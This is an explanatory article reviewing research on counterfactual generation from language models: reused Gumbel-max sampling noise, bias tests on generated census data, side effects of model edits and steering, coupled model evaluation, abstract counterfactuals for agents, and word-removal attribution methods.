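To test for bias, Chatzi and colleagues asked each model three times to generate census data for 50 fictional people. Neither model generated the number requested; Llama produced records for 127 people, 114 of whom had an income above zero, and Ministral produced records for 158. Each record listed, in order, the person's age, sex, citizenship, race, ethnicity, marital status, number of children, occupation, income and education.

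The order of the fields matters because the model generates each field from the ones before it. To measure the total effect of sex on income, the researchers changed the sex and regenerated everything after it. A female nurse might become a male engineer, and the income would change accordingly. To measure the direct effect, they changed the sex, copied the other fields up to and including occupation, and regenerated from income onwards. Education is generated after income, so it can't mediate any of the effect, although in real life it would be one of the main ways sex affects income.

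With Llama, the original men and women had the same median income, but most men's incomes stayed the same or fell when their sex changed to female, and most women's stayed the same or rose when theirs changed to male. This applied to both the direct and the total effect, which Chatzi and colleagues describe as moderate.

For example, suppose a list contains three women who earn 50,000, 60,000 and 70,000 dollars, and three men who earn the same amounts. Each woman would have earned 5,000 dollars more as a man, and each man 5,000 less as a woman. The median is still 60,000 for both groups. The women happen to have ages, jobs or noise values that favour higher incomes, which offsets the effect of their sex. Comparing each person with their own counterfactual removes this offset. A median can also miss an effect that changes only incomes far above or below it.

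Many runs with fresh noise would have given the same average effect, so this bias could have been found without shared noise, which is required only for claims about individual people.

The total effect varied more from person to person than the direct effect, surely in part because more fields could change. Misaligned noise may also have contributed. If a new occupation takes three tokens instead of one, the income that follows gets different noise and can change for that reason alone. The direct effect avoids this problem because income is the first field regenerated and gets its original noise back.

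Incomes might also change after any edit, just as the captain's story changed with her name. Such general sensitivity would raise incomes about as often as it lowered them, for both sexes. The fact that incomes moved in opposite directions for men and women is therefore better evidence of bias than the number of incomes that changed. However, the sample is small, and the people in it are not independent, because the model generated each record with the earlier ones in its context. Chatzi and colleagues did not report the effect of an edit that should be irrelevant, which would have been a useful comparison.

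They also changed each person's race and scored education from 1 for high school to 5 for a doctorate. In Ministral's counterfactuals, American Indian and Native Hawaiian people had more education when their race was changed to any other group, while Asian Americans had less. Changing Asian Americans to Black or African American also shifted their occupations from science and technology towards the humanities. Llama gave similar results.

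### Looking for side effects of model edits

Ravfogel and colleagues changed the model rather than the words to test whether common interventions have side effects. A precise edit should leave text on unrelated subjects unchanged.

One method they tested was MEMIT, which rewrites a fact by making a small change to the weights in a model's feed-forward layers. They applied it to GPT2-XL, a 2019 model from OpenAI. One edit changed the Louvre's location from Paris to Rome, and another changed koalas' habitat from Australia to New Zealand. They also tried MEMIT on Llama 3 8B, but no edit succeeded.

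Two other methods were forms of steering. For honesty, they used a published version of Llama 3 8B that shifts the output of its attention layers in a direction associated with truthful answers. For gender, they applied a method called MiMiC to both GPT2-XL and Llama 3 8B. MiMiC transforms the states for one group so that their mean and covariance match those of another group:

$$x \mapsto \mu_F + A(x - \mu_M), \qquad A\,\Sigma_M A^\top = \Sigma_F$$

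Here $x$ is the internal state at one layer, $\mu_M$ and $\Sigma_M$ are the mean and covariance of the states for biographies of men, and $\mu_F$ and $\Sigma_F$ are the same for biographies of women. Ravfogel and colleagues calculated the transformation from 15,000 pairs of professors' biographies in Bias in Bios, a dataset of short professional biographies labelled by occupation and gender. They applied it to every token at layer 16. Finally, they compared the base version of Llama 3 8B with its instruction-tuned version.

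For each altered model, they had the original model continue the first five words of 500 random Wikipedia sentences for up to 25 tokens. They inferred the noise from these continuations and reused it in the altered model. MEMIT had the smallest side effects, with an edit distance of 10–15%. In five randomly chosen examples for each MEMIT edit, only one continuation changed. The edit that relocated the Louvre, for example, changed the cast of an Indian film. Gender steering on GPT2-XL changed the continuations in all five of its examples.

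Instruction tuning changed the model's description of an Egyptian athlete from weightlifter to squash player. In another case, the model described an academic falsely both times, as a director of the Securities and Exchange Commission before tuning and as a politician after it.

### How small differences grow

An unaltered model would reproduce its text exactly, so any difference in these tests must come from the intervention. The size of the difference is harder to interpret because, as Ravfogel and colleagues point out, small variations in token choice accumulate quickly.

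A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose each token has probability $r$ of staying the same, and nothing matches after the first change. The expected share of changed tokens in a text of length $n$ is then

$$1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} r^t.$$

If $r$ is 0.99, this comes to 12% for 25 tokens, 37% for 100 tokens and 80% for 500. The distance Ravfogel and colleagues measured for MEMIT is therefore about what a 1% chance of change per token would produce. In longer texts, the same edit would appear to do far more damage. Real texts usually still share some words after they diverge, so these percentages are somewhat too high.

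A researcher could separate an intervention's direct effect from later drift by giving both networks the original text and comparing their next-token distributions at each position. Because both networks would receive the same preceding tokens, the formula for the probability that a token stays the same would measure how much the intervention itself disturbs each token.

### What happened to the Louvre

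Ravfogel and colleagues also looked at sentences that the MEMIT edit was supposed to change. They used thirteen prompts to generate sentences from the original GPT2-XL and kept the 75 that mentioned both Paris and the Louvre. Of the counterfactuals, 54.6% placed the museum in Rome and 45.4% still mentioned Paris.

The 45% figure doesn't measure how often the edit fails in ordinary use. Three of the thirteen prompts already contained "Paris", which an edit to the model cannot remove. Reusing the noise also makes the original city more likely to stay. Suppose that after "my trip to" the edit lowers the probability of "Paris" from 0.3 to 0.2, raises that of "Rome" from 0.05 to 0.3, and lowers the probabilities of all other words proportionally, from a total of 0.65 to 0.5. A fresh sample would contain "Paris" 20% of the time, but if the original text had "Paris" there, the counterfactual would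 keep it two thirds of the time.

Where the city did change, other details often changed too. In one original sentence, a Bernard le Gendre established the Louvre in Paris in 1308, while in its counterfactual, Pope Hadrian established it in Rome in 1108. Ravfogel and colleagues suggest that such changes come either from side effects of the edit or from the model's associations with the new city. The second explanation would not imply a flaw in the edit, since a pope fits Rome better than Paris as a founder. One could test it by writing "Rome" into the original sentence by hand and letting the unedited model continue with the same noise. If a pope appeared there too, the word "Rome" would be enough to explain the change of founder.

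Gender steering gave stranger results on biographies. In five published examples from GPT2-XL, the steering changed the universities and fields of research mentioned, but no text gained a female pronoun. One professor's pronoun changed from "she" to "he", the opposite of the intended direction. Five examples are too few to judge the method. The next section covers a later study that tested gender steering again.

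### Comparing models with the same noise

*Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea from one altered model to several different ones. Each model answers the same prompt with the same noise, so none gets a luckier draw. Since they all start at the first token, setting the same random seed is enough. The models must share a vocabulary because each noise value belongs to a particular token. The paper also notes that PyTorch's standard sampler already implements the Gumbel-max rule. For text from that sampler, Gumbel-max is therefore the actual sampling mechanism, not just a convention.

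Shared noise does not change any model's average score on a benchmark, but it can make the difference between two scores easier to measure. If $R$ and $R'$ are the models' scores, then

$$\mathrm{Var}_{\text{separate}}(R - R') = \mathrm{Var}_{\text{shared}}(R - R') + 2\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{shared}}(R, R').$$

Suppose one model answers a two-choice question correctly with probability 0.6 and another does so with probability 0.7. With separate noise, the variance of the difference in correctness is 0.24 + 0.21 = 0.45. With shared noise and a stable sampler, the better model is right whenever the other one is, so they differ only 10% of the time and the variance is 0.09. The same precision then takes a fifth as many samples. In a case this simple, one could also read the two probabilities directly instead of sampling.

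Corvelo Benz and colleagues tested this on Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters and on three versions of the 8B model compressed by storing its weights less precisely. On multiple-choice questions in college computer science, shared noise gave an equally accurate comparison of the 1B and 3B models with 40% fewer samples. The reduction reached 75% for the most similar models, but there was none for very different models.

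The gain was less reliable across eight models from the Qwen family. Sharing noise saved at least 10% of samples for about 40% of model pairs on the computer science questions, 61% on school mathematics and 32% on programming. The mathematics prompt asked for a single number, while the programming answers were whole functions. Drift could explain why sharing noise helped less often with longer answers, though the tasks also differ in other ways.

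Multiple-choice tests also often have the model give its most likely answer, which leaves no sampling noise to share.

### When shared noise changes a ranking

Many rankings instead use win rates. A judge compares two models' answers to the same question, and each model's score is the share of comparisons it wins. Corvelo Benz and colleagues prove that shared noise can change these scores even with unlimited data. If one model gives the better of two possible answers with probability 0.6 and the other does so with probability 0.7, the weaker model wins 18% of the time with separate noise, and the stronger one wins 28%. With shared noise, the weaker model never wins and the stronger one wins 10% of the time. The gap is 10 points in both cases, but with shared noise many of the wins that were due to chance become ties.

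With three or more models, this can reverse the order. The researchers constructed an example in which three models answer two questions with the following probabilities of giving the better answer.

| Model | Question 1 | Question 2 | Average win rate, separate noise | Average win rate, shared noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.155 | 0.053 |
| B | 0.48 | 0.90 | 0.157 | 0.023 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.89 | 0.162 | 0.030 |

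Model A comes last with separate noise and first with shared noise. It gives the better answer 70% of the time on average, compared with 69% for B and 69.5% for C, so the ranking with shared noise looks more sensible here. However, the reversal depends on giving no credit for ties. If a tie counted as half a win, both methods would rank the models A, C, B, because sharing noise doesn't change the gap between wins and losses when there are only two possible answers.

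The effect on real models was much smaller. Corvelo Benz and colleagues had GPT-4o judge answers to 500 chat questions, with ten random seeds for each. The 8B Llama model and its 8-bit compressed version tied for first with separate noise, but the uncompressed model ranked first alone with shared noise. Among the Qwen models, shared noise also broke a tie between a model and its 8-bit version, but in favour of the compressed version. Compression rarely improves a model, so it's hard to say that sharing noise revealed the true order in both cases.

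The newest model in these comparisons is Qwen3-8B, from 2025. The researchers turned off its reasoning mode, so it answered without writing out its reasoning first. Long reasoning would leave much more room for drift.

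## When the same token means something else

With reused noise, the token the sampler originally drew is always at least as likely in the counterfactual as in a fresh sample. Favouring the original token in this way makes sense only if it means the same thing in both contexts. Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*, argue that the meaning often changes when a language model acts as an agent, choosing actions in a game or another environment. They replace the token with an abstraction, a variable for what the action means in its context, and ask the counterfactual question about that variable.

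### A bear and a lion

In their example, an agent in an imaginary adventure game meets a bear in the woods and answers a numbered menu by writing "1", "2" or "3". It picks 2, which means hiding. The counterfactual question is what it would have done if it had met a lion in the jungle, where option 2 means facing the animal. The table adds illustrative probabilities and two cautious options in the lion scenario.

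| Option | With the bear | Probability | With the lion | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | face it | 0.10 | climb a tree | 0.45 |
| 2 | hide | 0.60 | face it | 0.15 |
| 3 | run away | 0.30 | back away | 0.40 |

Gumbel-max sampling keeps option 2 with probability

$$R_2 = \frac{1}{0.60\,(1 + 3 + 2.67)} = 0.25,$$

where 3 and 2.67 are the ratios 0.45/0.15 and 0.40/0.15. With fresh noise, the probability would be 0.15. Having hidden from a bear thus makes the agent more likely to walk up to a lion.

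The answer also depends on how the game numbers its options. Suppose "face it" and "back away" swap numbers in the lion's menu, and the agent still gives each action the same probability. The probability of option 2, which now means backing away, falls by a third, from 0.60 to 0.40, while that of option 3 halves. Counterfactual stability therefore rules out a switch to option 3, and the counterfactual probability of facing the lion drops from 25% to zero. Lorberbom and colleagues remarked in 2021 that the case for Gumbel-max rests on intuition. That intuition has little appeal when the outcome that is supposed to persist is an option number whose meaning has changed.

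Now suppose the abstraction is whether the agent is cautious or bold. The agent is cautious with probability 0.90 when it meets the bear and 0.85 when it meets the lion. We observed caution with the bear. If we apply Gumbel-max noise to this two-valued variable and replace the bear with the lion, the agent stays cautious with probability 0.944 and faces the lion with probability only 0.056. The cautious options share the 0.944 in their usual proportion of 45 to 40.

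| Method | Climb a tree | Face the lion | Back away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh noise | 45% | 15% | 40% |
| Reused token noise | 49% | 25% | 26% |
| Reused token noise, two options renumbered | 37% | 0% | 63% |
| Gumbel-max noise on "cautious or bold" | 50% | 5.6% | 44.4% |

### Longer menus and free text

A second difficulty arises when the new menu has more options than the old one. Pona and colleagues point out that the original draw included no noise for the extra options, so there is none to reuse. In their comparisons, they set the missing noise to zero, and when the new menu was shorter, they discarded the surplus noise.

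Zero is an unfavourable value, since about 63% of standard Gumbel draws are higher. Its effect is easy to calculate. If an added option has probability $q$ in a fresh sample, then the largest sum among the other options follows a Gumbel distribution shifted by $\log(1-q)$. On average over the original outcomes, the new option beats this with probability

$$e^{-(1-q)/q}.$$

An option that should come up 50% of the time would come up 37% of the time, and one that should come up 25% of the time would come up only 5% of the time. Drawing fresh Gumbel noise for the added options would avoid this distortion, as Ravfogel and colleagues already do for positions past the end of the original text. The noise for those options is missing only if one models the menu as the whole set of outcomes. A language model's sampler draws noise for its entire vocabulary, including the token "3", whether or not the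 game offers a third option. Varying menus are therefore a problem for the comparison that Pona and colleagues made, but a smaller one for token-level counterfactuals in general. The changed meaning of "2" remains a problem either way.

In open text, the agent describes its action in its own words and can express one meaning in many ways, but the noise is tied to individual tokens and positions. Suppose an American biography contains the word "attorney", and an edit to the prompt moves the person to London. The original noise favours "attorney" at that position but not "solicitor", although "solicitor" would preserve the meaning. If the new sentence mentions the profession two tokens later, the noise there is unrelated to the original choice. Pona and colleagues conclude that token-level inference carries little or no meaning from one text to the other.

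### Counterfactuals over meanings in three steps

Pona and colleagues describe the agent with two equations. The state $s$ contains the prompt and the model's parameters, so the same equations cover a changed prompt and a changed network:

$$a = f_A(s, U_A), \qquad y = f_Y(a, s, U_Y).$$

The first produces the action $a$, which may be one token or a whole text. The second takes the state as an input when it assigns the action its meaning $y$, so "2" can count as cautious in the woods and bold in the jungle. The noise $U_Y$ allows for uncertainty about the meaning, for example when a classifier gives a 70% probability that a text describes a nurse.

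Suppose the agent took an action with meaning $y$ in state $s$, and we want its action in state $s'$. The method has the three steps of Pearl's procedure, followed through at the level of meaning:

1. Infer the noise behind the meaning:

$$P(u \mid s, y) = \frac{P(y \mid s, u)\,P(u)}{P(y \mid s)}.$$

2. Use this noise in the new state to obtain a distribution over meanings, $P^*(y')$. This involves generating actions in $s'$ with fresh token noise and labelling them with the inferred $U_Y$.

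3. Turn the meanings back into actions:

$$P^*(a') = \sum_{y'} P^*(y')\,\frac{P(y' \mid s', a')\,P(a' \mid s')}{P(y' \mid s')}.$$

The fraction in step 3 is the probability of an action given its meaning, by Bayes' rule. One can also read the step as reweighting the ordinary probabilities of the actions. In the lion example, it multiplies the probability of each cautious action by 0.944/0.85, or 1.11, and that of facing the lion by 0.056/0.15, or 0.37. Because the method only changes how often each action appears, an abstract counterfactual is always something the model could have produced in an ordinary run from the new state.

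This lets researchers use the method without access to the model's weights or sampler. They generate many texts in the new state, label them, and draw from them with adjusted sampling weights. The drawback is that this can require many texts. If the steered model describes a dentist in one text out of a hundred, they need to generate about a hundred to find one counterfactual dentist.

The "cautious or bold" calculation also loses information about the individual action. If we apply it to an unchanged situation, the agent always stays cautious but runs from the bear a third of the time, even though we saw the agent hide. A token-level counterfactual would have reproduced the original action. Pona and colleagues acknowledge that their method infers outcomes for groups of actions instead of individual ones. The result is closer to a prediction for a response of the same kind than to an account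 of what this response would have been.

They also prove that the method is consistent with interventional generation. Averaging the counterfactual distribution over all values of the noise, weighted by their original probabilities, gives the ordinary distribution of actions in the new state. In the lion example, the agent is cautious with the bear in 90% of runs and then has a 5.6% chance of facing the lion. In the other 10%, it faces the bear and, under Gumbel-max, certainly faces the lion too. The total chance of facing the lion is 5% plus 10%, which is the original 15%. Oberst and Sontag had shown that token-level counterfactuals have the same property, so consistency is no reason to prefer one method over the other.

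### What noise a fixed meaning leaves to infer

The formulas have a problem when the abstraction is a fixed function of the state and the action. In the bear example, hiding is always cautious and facing the bear is always bold, so $U_Y$ has no effect on the label. The probability $P(y \mid s, u)$ is then the same for every $u$, and step 1 leaves the noise distribution unchanged. Step 2 gives the ordinary 85% and 15%, and the weights in step 3 are all 1. Applied literally, the method uses no information from the agent's choice and gives the same answer as fresh sampling.

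This case occurs in one of the paper's own experiments, which uses MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text adventures with annotations about the ethics of each scene. The labels are fixed, and Pona and colleagues call the resulting distribution "degenerate". Their charts nevertheless show counterfactual probabilities that differ from those of fresh sampling. The appendices don't explain the difference, because they specify neither the function $f_Y$ nor the distribution of $U_Y$. The main text mentions inferring noise for the "combined mechanism" of choosing an action and labelling it, so presumably the calculation gives the abstraction a single noise term that also covers the choice of action. The figure of 5.6% above relies on that reading.

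When the labels come from an uncertain classifier, the literal formulas produce an update, but it oddly shrinks as the classifier becomes more certain. Suppose a classifier gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 and Gumbel-max noise determines the label. The probability of facing the lion then falls from 15% to 9.8%. With a classifier that gives the correct label 0.99, it falls only to 14.2%, and with a perfect classifier it does not fall at all. This happens because step 1 averages over $U_A$, so the classifier's uncertainty about the label carries over between the situations but the agent's tendency to be cautious does not. Using a single noise term for both choosing and labelling avoids this, since a perfect classifier then gives the full update.

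That reading still requires an assumption about the noise. In *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, Beckers (2025) uses a two-output example to show that the same output probabilities are consistent with a counterfactual probability of either 0 or 1.

The bear example is less extreme. Each value of the noise determines whether the agent is cautious or bold with each animal. We know that the agent is bold with the bear in 10% of runs and with the lion in 15%, but not how far these runs overlap. If it is bold with the lion in every run in which it is bold with the bear, the remaining 5% of runs in which it is bold with the lion must come from the 90% in which it is cautious with the bear. The probability that it would have been bold with the lion, given that it was cautious with the bear, is then 5/90, or 5.6%. If there is no overlap, the probability is 15/90, or 16.7%.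 Gumbel-max gives the lower end of this range, as does every other mechanism with counterfactual stability, because the variable has only two values. With a different mechanism, observing caution with the bear could even make boldness with the lion slightly more likely than it would be with fresh noise.

### Who chooses the meaning

Either a person or another language model can define an abstraction. In the supervised version, an expert defines the categories and supplies annotations or trains a classifier on labelled examples. In the unsupervised version, Pona and colleagues pool texts from the original and changed states and ask GPT-4o mini, a small 2024 model from OpenAI, to divide them into topics. The model then assigns each text to a topic, and its probabilities for the topic numbers serve as the abstraction's distribution.

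Pona and colleagues advise against categories that are too coarse or too fine. With only one category, every action has the same meaning, and the method reduces to fresh sampling. At the other extreme, where each option's number is its category, applying Gumbel-max noise to the abstraction reproduces the token-level answer, a 25% chance of facing the lion.

Two abstractions with the same granularity can give different counterfactuals. The same game can also be described by whether the agent stays where it is or leaves. Hiding and facing either animal count as staying, while running, climbing and backing away count as leaving. The agent stays with probability 0.70 in the woods and 0.15 in the jungle. If it stayed in the woods, the Gumbel-max probability that it would also have stayed in the jungle is 0.15/0.70, or 21%. The only way to stay with the lion is to face it, so the observation raises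 the probability of facing the lion from 15% to 21%, whereas under "cautious or bold" the same observation lowered it.

Both descriptions of hiding are accurate. The model's output doesn't show which is the right one to keep, and somebody studying courage will choose differently from somebody studying movement. Pona and colleagues mention the need to define an abstraction as a limitation and suggest discovered topics as a way to ease it. Using discovered topics means that no expert has to define the abstraction, but the choice then depends on a second model and on which differences happen to stand out in its sample of texts.

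### Experiments with games, biographies and emotions

In the MACHIAVELLI benchmark, the agent was OLMo-1B, an open model from 2024. In one scene it chose option 0, which led to physical harm. In a different scene, abstract counterfactuals raised the probability of the options that also led to harm, while token-level counterfactuals raised the probability of option 0, regardless of what that option meant in the new scene. Pona and colleagues present only a few such scenes, about harm, manipulation and killing, as illustrations. They did not measure a success rate across the benchmark.

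The experiments on free text are larger. In one, Pona and colleagues repeat the experiment in which Ravfogel and colleagues used MiMiC to steer GPT2-XL towards women's biographies. The model completed 250 biographies from Bias in Bios, given the first eight tokens of each. For the supervised abstraction, Pona and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise 28 professions.

The other experiment uses GoEmotions, a collection of 58,000 Reddit comments labelled with 27 emotions and a neutral category. The researchers replaced the last token of each prompt with the model's most probable alternative and compared the emotions in the continuations. They did this with GPT2-XL and Llama-3.2-1B, a small 2024 model from Meta.

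One measurement is how often the most probable label across a set of counterfactual texts differs from the original text's label. The other is how often the original label is more probable in those texts than in texts generated with fresh noise.

| Change and model | Abstraction | Label changes: abstract / token-level | Label becomes more probable: abstract / token-level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender steering, GPT2-XL | profession | 4% / 40% | 98% / 59% |
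| Gender steering, GPT2-XL | discovered topic | 12% / 38% | 98% / 73% |
| Replaced token, GPT2-XL | emotion | 2% / 32% | 96% / 68% |
| Replaced token, GPT2-XL | discovered topic | 27% / 54% | 87% / 48% |
| Replaced token, Llama-3.2-1B | emotion | 5% / 37% | 97% / 67% |
| Replaced token, Llama-3.2-1B | discovered topic | 41% / 67% | 75% / 47% |

Abstract counterfactuals keep the label more often in every row. The results are weaker for discovered topics, especially on Llama-3.2-1B, where the topic changes in 41% of cases. In the emotion experiment, the token-level figures are also worse for these topics. This suggests that the topics are harder to preserve than the 28 emotion labels, perhaps because they are more specific to the original text.

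The last column gives some support to the complaint about lost meaning. With discovered topics in the emotion experiment, reusing token noise made the original topic more probable only about half the time, roughly what one would expect if the noise carried no information about the topic. For emotions and professions, the figures of 59% to 68% suggest that some information survives.

Pona and colleagues also used a separate model to turn each text into a vector and measured how similar the counterfactuals of one original were to each other. The abstract counterfactuals were more similar than the token-level ones in 72% to 82% of comparisons. This advantage depends on inferring the token noise, because with recorded noise all token-level counterfactuals of one original would be identical.

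### A score that the method is built to achieve

Abstract counterfactuals use the original label to decide which texts to favour, so they should be expected to preserve that label better than a method that doesn't use it. A much cruder procedure, which generates text from the altered model with fresh noise and discards any text with a different profession, would also score well. The label would hardly ever change, and its probability would nearly always be higher than under fresh sampling, even though the procedure inferred no noise. These two measurements therefore confirm that the conditioning works, but they cannot show that the resulting text is closer to what the model "would have written".

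The classifier's mistakes also affect the measurements, because the same kind of label both guides the method and scores it. The F1 score is 0.85 for the profession classifier and 0.63 for the emotion classifier, where 1 is perfect. If the classifier mistakes a paralegal for an attorney, the method looks for more texts with the "attorney" label, and those texts count as successes.

A published example shows how this can work against the token-level method. The original text describes a reporter from New Jersey who founded a news website. In the token-level counterfactual, the reporter has earned a law degree and is now the managing editor of a weekly column. The classifier labels her an attorney, so the profession counts as changed, although most readers would probably still call her a journalist. The abstract counterfactual describes a Ms. Williams who reports for public television, and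 the classifier correctly labels her a journalist.

Human readers or an independently trained classifier could check whether such errors affect the overall result. A more demanding test would measure features the method did not condition on. If preserving the profession also preserved the person's field of work, career stage or the tone of the text better than discarding mismatched samples does, the method would be retaining something about the original beyond the label. The similarity scores are more independent because they come from a separate model, but they compare the counterfactuals with each other, not with the original text.

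### When steering really changes the profession

If steering a model towards women makes it write about fewer surgeons and more nurses, a researcher studying bias would want to know. Pona and colleagues, however, treat a changed profession as a side effect that the counterfactual should avoid. Selecting the texts that kept their profession does not change the steered model, so its users would still get more texts about nurses.

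How much the method hides depends on how one summarises its results. Suppose the original model completes a prompt with a surgeon 60% of the time and a nurse 40% of the time, and steering changes this to 36% and 64%. With Gumbel-max noise on the profession, every nurse stays a nurse, and each surgeon has a 60% chance of staying a surgeon. Out of 100 biographies, 24 change from surgeon to nurse, so the averages still show the full effect, as the consistency result requires.

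However, the reported change rate would be zero, because it uses only the most probable label for each original, and for the surgeons that is still "surgeon". The 4% that Pona and colleagues found for professions is therefore compatible with a sizeable effect of steering. They could get an unbiased estimate by drawing one counterfactual per biography and counting how many professions differ. With any method that satisfies the consistency result, this count can't be lower than the shift in the overall shares, which is 24 points here.

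There are also good reasons to hold the profession fixed. Someone may want to know how the model would describe this nurse if it treated her as a man, much as Chatzi and colleagues copied each invented person's occupation to measure the direct effect of sex on income. The answer would show gender's direct effect on the text, but not its effect through the profession.

Pona and colleagues also consider whether conditioning on texts about men could undo the steering. They found similar shares of male and female pronouns with both kinds of counterfactual, so their method apparently does not undo the steering any more than reusing token noise does. In the reporter example, a "he" in the original becomes "she" or "Ms." in both versions. This is a better sign for gender steering than the five examples from Ravfogel and colleagues, none of which gained a female pronoun. However, comparing the two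 methods does not show how well the steering worked.

Interventional generation could separate these explanations. For each of the 250 openings, one would generate many texts with fresh noise from both the original and the steered model. The original model's texts show how much the profession varies by chance. If their most probable profession differs from the one in the observed text for 40% of the openings, the token-level method's 40% is not evidence about steering. The difference between the two sets of texts shows the effect of steering on professions. If there is no difference, preserving the profession hides no effect of steering, and if there is one, its size can be reported next to the counterfactuals. Pona and colleagues use texts with fresh noise only for their second measurement, which records whether the original label became more probable but not by how much.

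### Whether the first choice is evidence at all

The lion example relies on the expectation that an agent who hides from a bear would also avoid a lion. This is reasonable for a person, because we don't know their character and we learn something about it when they hide. A language model's character, in so far as it has one, is in its weights and prompt, which were already used to calculate the 15% probability of facing the lion. If we know the weights and prompt, then when the model chooses to hide, we learn only which random numbers the sampler drew.

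Beckers draws the consequence that one should ignore the original output and simply run the model on the new prompt. In symbols, if the prompt was $x$ and the output $y$, the counterfactual output for a different prompt $x^*$ has the distribution

$$P^*(y^* \mid x, y, x^*) = P(y^* \mid x^*).$$

Beckers calls this the simple semantics. It makes counterfactual generation the same as interventional generation for any changed prompt, and it works with every commercial model. On this view, the probability of facing the lion is 15%, and the meaning of "2" poses no problem.

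In this argument, the sampler is truly random rather than a function of hidden noise. According to Beckers, a counterfactual should keep any outcome whose causes are the same in the real and imagined cases. In Pearl's guessing game, the result of the coin toss stays the same under a different guess because the guess didn't influence it. In a language model, every token depends on all the text before it, so changing the prompt changes the causes of every later token, and none of them carries over.

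Beckers supports this interpretation with the example of a sampler that uses the time of day as its random seed. If we took the implementation literally, the most likely answer to a different prompt could depend on whether we imagine asking it on Tuesday or on Wednesday. Programmers do not usually regard such details as part of what a probabilistic program means, and Beckers proposes to ignore them here too.

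The simple semantics' treatment of small edits is harder to accept. It returns the original output with certainty if the prompt is unchanged, but adding a comma produces a fresh sample that may have nothing in common with the original, even when the comma barely changes any probability. With reused noise, the text usually changes only slightly in that case.

For those who want to stay close to the original, Beckers offers a filtered version, which takes the ordinary distribution for the new prompt and removes only the outcomes that counterfactual stability forbids. In the lion example, stability forbids none of the three options after the agent has hidden, so option 2 stays at 15% instead of rising to 25%. But the filtered version is no longer consistent with interventional generation. In the "cautious or bold" example, it has a cautious agent face the lion 15% of the time and a bold one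 always, which averages to 23.5% when the true figure is 15%. Beckers describes the filter as a bias that suits some purposes, so this may be acceptable, but it makes the filter unsuitable for estimating average effects.

Counterfactual explanations should not aim to stay close to the original output, because a method that favours that output makes it harder to find edits that change it. Beckers instead suggests a filter that keeps only outputs that differ a lot from the original relative to the size of the edit. The paper, published in July 2026 in the proceedings of a conference on knowledge representation, contains no experiments, and the filter has not been tested yet.

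Abstract counterfactuals have a clearer justification when the language model represents something else. Pona and colleagues mention simulations in which language models play the people in a society. The randomness in these simulations may represent differences between people, so that one run represents a timid traveller and another a reckless one. Carrying caution over from the bear to the lion then means following the same traveller. Assuming that a traveller who is cautious with the bear would also be cautious with the lion requires evidence about people, because how strongly caution in one situation goes with caution in another cannot be inferred from the language model's probabilities.

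### Commands whose meaning stays the same

The objection about changing meanings is weaker where the output follows a fixed format. *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (Farzaneh, D'Oro and Simeone, 2026) studies an agent that configures a mobile phone network. An operator asks in plain language for, say, eight users with a given schedule and traffic load. Llama 3 8B-Instruct turns the request into a structured command, the network runs, and the model writes a report on speed and delay. The operator may then ask what the report would have said for a different request. The field for the number of users means the same in every command, so favouring the original token there does not reverse its meaning.

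Their structural model includes the network as well as the agent. They record the language model's Gumbel noise and reuse it to generate the new command and report. The noise in the network, such as random variation in radio signals and traffic, is unknown, so they train a neural network to infer it from the observed measurements, then run a simplified simulator with the inferred noise. For comparison, they rerun the whole system on the edited request with fresh noise.

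Across 100 test cases, reusing the noise reduced the average error in predicted transmission speed from 0.28 to 0.15 and in predicted delay from 0.52 to 0.35. GPT-4, acting as a judge, chose the report with reused noise over the freshly generated one as closer to the correct report in 92% of cases.

The "correct" report in this test came from running the edited request with the original random seed. A method that reuses noise should do well against a reference that does the same, so the 92% mostly shows that Farzaneh and colleagues could recover the network's noise from its measurements. This reference makes sense for an operator, because the actual radio conditions at that hour would have affected either request. The case for reusing the language model's random numbers is weaker, and the experiment does not test it separately. The requests state nearly every setting, so sampling can change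 little in the command, and most of the gain may come from reusing the network's noise. Rerunning the test with the same network noise but fresh noise in the language model would show how much reusing the model's random numbers contributes.

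## Deleting, masking and replacing words in the prompt

To find out which part of a prompt led to an output, researchers delete, mask or replace a word, run the model again and measure how much the output changes. This requires no access to the sampler or its noise, but the result depends on what takes the word's place.

### One word, several scores

Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, describe the simplest measure, called leave-one-out. If a classifier gives the text $x$ the label $y$ with probability $f(y \mid x)$, the importance of the word $x_i$ is

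$$g(x_i \mid x) = f(y \mid x) - f(y \mid x_{-i}),$$

where $x_{-i}$ is the text without that word. For a model that writes text, $f$ can be the share of runs in which the output has some characteristic, such as being toxic.

The formula does not specify how to remove the word. *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization* (Kim, Yi and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a film review, "It's also, clearly, great fun", which a classifier rates as positive with probability 0.979. The table shows how the score of the second comma, which should hardly affect the rating, changes with the method of removal.

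| What replaces the comma | Probability of "positive" | Importance of the comma |
|---|---|---|
| a padding token | 0.890 | 0.089 |
| "a" | 0.977 | 0.002 |
| "not" | 0.457 | 0.522 |
| average over plausible tokens | about 0.978 | about 0.001 |

Padding is filler that programs add to make texts equal in length, so it doesn't normally appear in the middle of a sentence. The comma seems to matter in the first row because the classifier's confidence is lower on odd input. "Not" gives a grammatical sentence with the opposite meaning.

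Deletion has the same two faults. Deleting "good" from "The film is not good" leaves a fragment. Deleting "not" leaves a fluent sentence with the opposite meaning. The resulting change in the output shows that the model understands negation, but not what it would do if it lacked that word's information. Replacing a word can also destroy a meaning that several words form together. Changing "cake" to "bread" in "The exam was a piece of cake" removes the claim that the exam was easy, although "cake" on its own has nothing to do with exams.

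The last row of the table shows Kim and colleagues' remedy. They use BERT, a 2018 language model from Google that fills in blanks, to estimate how likely each token is at the position of the comma, then average the classifier's output over the candidates, weighted by those likelihoods. "Not" has a likelihood of only 0.002 and "a" of 0.009. The average is 0.978, assuming that all the other candidates, including the comma itself, leave the probability at 0.979.

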